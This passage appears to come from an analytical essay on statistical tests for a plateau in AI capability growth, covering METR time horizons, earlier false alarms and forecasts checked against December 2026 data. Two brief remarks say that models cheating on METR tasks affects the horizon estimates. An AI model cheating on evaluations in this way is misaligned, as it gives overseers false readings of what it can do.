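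Information criteria are a quicker alternative when there are too few later models. They add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the curve fits. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for example, is

AIC = n · ln(S/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lower total wins. With eight models, a logistic beats an exponential on the AIC if it cuts the squared errors by 22%, which is too easy with so little data. A version corrected for small samples requires a cut of 69%. With 20 models the corrected version requires only 15%. The penalty is no protection against badly measured horizons, and a curve that wins on past data can still forecast badly, so rolling forecasts should decide when the two methods disagree.

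### Looking once or twice, not every month

Testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, as searching for the best break date does. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing dataset, a test at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance is higher when testing a slope. An analyst who tests after every release and announces the first significant result will eventually announce a slowdown that isn't there.

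The simplest remedy is to register two looks at the data, one after twelve months and one after eighteen, and to allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each, so that the total chance is at most 5%. The threshold of 1.96 standard errors used above already corresponds to 2.5% in a one-sided test for a fall. People can still follow every release in between, as long as they don't count those readings as test results.

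Public debate routinely breaks this rule, because people tend to discuss a plateau just after a disappointing model is released. The series then ends at that release, so its last point is much more likely to be low than it would be by chance.

### Checks before declaring a plateau

A second measure must also cross its own threshold. The ECI is suitable because its error for a single model is equivalent to somewhat less than half a doubling, so a year of data is enough to detect a halving of the growth rate. Using it also protects against defects peculiar to METR's tasks. However, both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is weak evidence about judgment.

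The next step is to rule out faults in the test, such as too few hard tasks, changes in the treatment of cheating, or missing models. Another fault could hide a slowdown. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra notes that a month-long software project can often be split into pieces that several people could do in parallel, whereas a one-hour debugging task cannot. An agent that can do each piece might then manage the whole project with little extra ability, and its horizon in hours would rise sharply. A colleague of hers suggests instead measuring how long a large team would need, since that time would grow more slowly for such projects.

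Finally, the analyst should look for a cause in compute, data or training methods. A plateau with no identified cause can still be real, but the analyst should be less confident in it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, slower growth in spending would be an early warning of a plateau.

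### Two earlier alarms

In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The evidence was mostly unpublished experience inside AI companies, and it concerned only pretraining.

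METR's chart did not exist yet, but we can apply the test in retrospect using its later measurements. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 39 minutes, doubling about every 7.3 months. That was close to the long-run doubling time of about seven months and far from even the slowdown threshold. That December, OpenAI demonstrated o3, whose benchmark results were "well beyond what was anticipated", as Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5*. When o3 came out in April 2025, its horizon was nearly three times o1's. Sutskever may well have been right about pretraining, but it was a mistake to extend his claim to AI capability in general, and naming the measure in advance would have prevented it.

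The second alarm followed GPT-5 in August 2025. Many commentators took its modest gains as a sign that progress was stalling, while people who followed METR's data mostly claimed only that growth was not super-exponential. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's new figures, which gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, compared with 20. One reader replied that the 80% figure was strong evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, whose curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that the scenario put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by the end of August, when the actual best was about 75%.

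On the figures available that week, the horizon had doubled every 197 days since o3. METR's later estimates for the same two models depend so heavily on the choice of tasks that the comparison could not have shown whether growth had slowed. Over the longer, more informative baseline from o1 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 135 days, faster than the long-run trend, so the test would have shown no slowdown.

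The reader who doubted the AI 2027 curve was right about the deadline, because Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes at the end of 2025. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months too early at that point. The SWE-bench marker had a different fault. OpenAI later found defective problems in the benchmark, which meant that a model that solved everything honestly would have scored only about 84%.

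Careful forecasters also overcorrected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August, and that its absence made artificial general intelligence before 2029 "substantially less likely". Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl looked at several measures in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* and judged further improvement more likely than a plateau. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year.

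The minimum window matters as much as the thresholds. GPT-4's November 2023 update had almost the same horizon as the original model from eight months earlier, so a test with no minimum window could have indicated a plateau then. At a doubling time of seven months, the update was only slightly more than one doubling below trend, and noise can produce a gap of that size.

This back-test can reveal only false alarms, because METR's series contains no known plateau for the procedure to detect. The procedure's detection rate has to come from calculations like those above.

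### Published markers

Forecasts with dates and numbers can serve as tests because forecasters cannot adjust them afterwards. In late 2025 a METR employee informally polled about a dozen colleagues on the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, provided METR still reported a comparable figure. They thought there was only about a 60% chance that METR would, since it had too few long tasks. A 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra would exceed both thresholds.

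In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. Astra is at the top of her January range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's release in early September, it will reach about 85 hours by the end of the year, between her two forecasts. Her March guess may have relied too much on Opus 4.6, although that model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

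The AI Futures Project's markers give mixed evidence of a plateau. According to Naam, the chart in its original scenario had AI models completing months-long tasks by now, so a one-week horizon is at least two doublings behind. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pace of AI research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. thezvi also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected research to speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR estimated about 2 times. A shortfall on one marker is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

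Two forecasts outside METR's series proved much too cautious. One concerns a model's time horizon on tasks it must answer without writing out any reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though few of the test tasks are still too hard for the model.

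The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. A single test cannot measure a growth rate, but these results are hard to reconcile with a plateau in hacking ability during 2026.

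The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Its questions about benchmark scores on fixed dates could serve as markers for a plateau test. The panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive are unsuitable because they may take decades to resolve. As thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*, people who discuss AI timelines also often have different milestones in mind, which makes their dates hard to compare.

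### The series in December 2026

Nobody registered this test a year ago, so applying it now is a judgment made after the fact. Using METR's January 2026 estimate as the baseline limits how much hindsight can influence the test. That estimate is a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 on TH1.1, which puts the slowdown threshold at about 5.7 months and the inflection threshold at 8.6 months.

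The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is well inside both thresholds. Compared with METR's faster estimate of 89 days for models since 2024, it would mean a drop in slope of about a fifth, which is still short of the slowdown threshold. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That has not happened so far, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

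The figure is second-hand and rests on new tasks, many with estimated human times, so the conclusion should hold even if the figure is well off. From Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from 5.3 to about 40 hours in a little over nine months, or one doubling every 3.2 months. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the doubling time would be 4.9 months, and neither threshold would be met. If it were 10 hours, the doubling time would be about ten months, beyond the inflection threshold. An error that large is conceivable, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR treated cheating.

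The ECI makes it less likely. At 5 points per doubling, a 3.6-month doubling time means a gain of 16.7 points a year. That is close to the public frontier's 14 to 16 points a year and to the 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

| Series | Slowdown | Passed inflection | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| METR's 80% horizon, to early 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
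| Epoch Capabilities Index, public models | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | Unreadable | Unreadable | Not met |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| METR's judgment tasks | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable |

The rows for OpenAI's research tasks use only the success rates for March and October. Two dates give only one growth rate, so they cannot reveal a slowdown. OpenAI also publishes monthly success rates, and a long enough run of them, measured by one method, would provide an earlier rate for comparison. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew too fast to count as a plateau, while the estimate of the 80% horizon is too fragile to be evidence for or against one. On judgment tasks, METR has only coarse grades a year apart, which have no unit for expressing a growth rate.

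A test registered now, with Astra's 40-hour horizon as its starting point, would first be applied in December 2027, when the baseline trend would reach about 700 hours. METR may not have enough tasks of that length to confirm growth at the old rate, but rejecting a plateau would take only a few models with horizons reliably above 100 hours.
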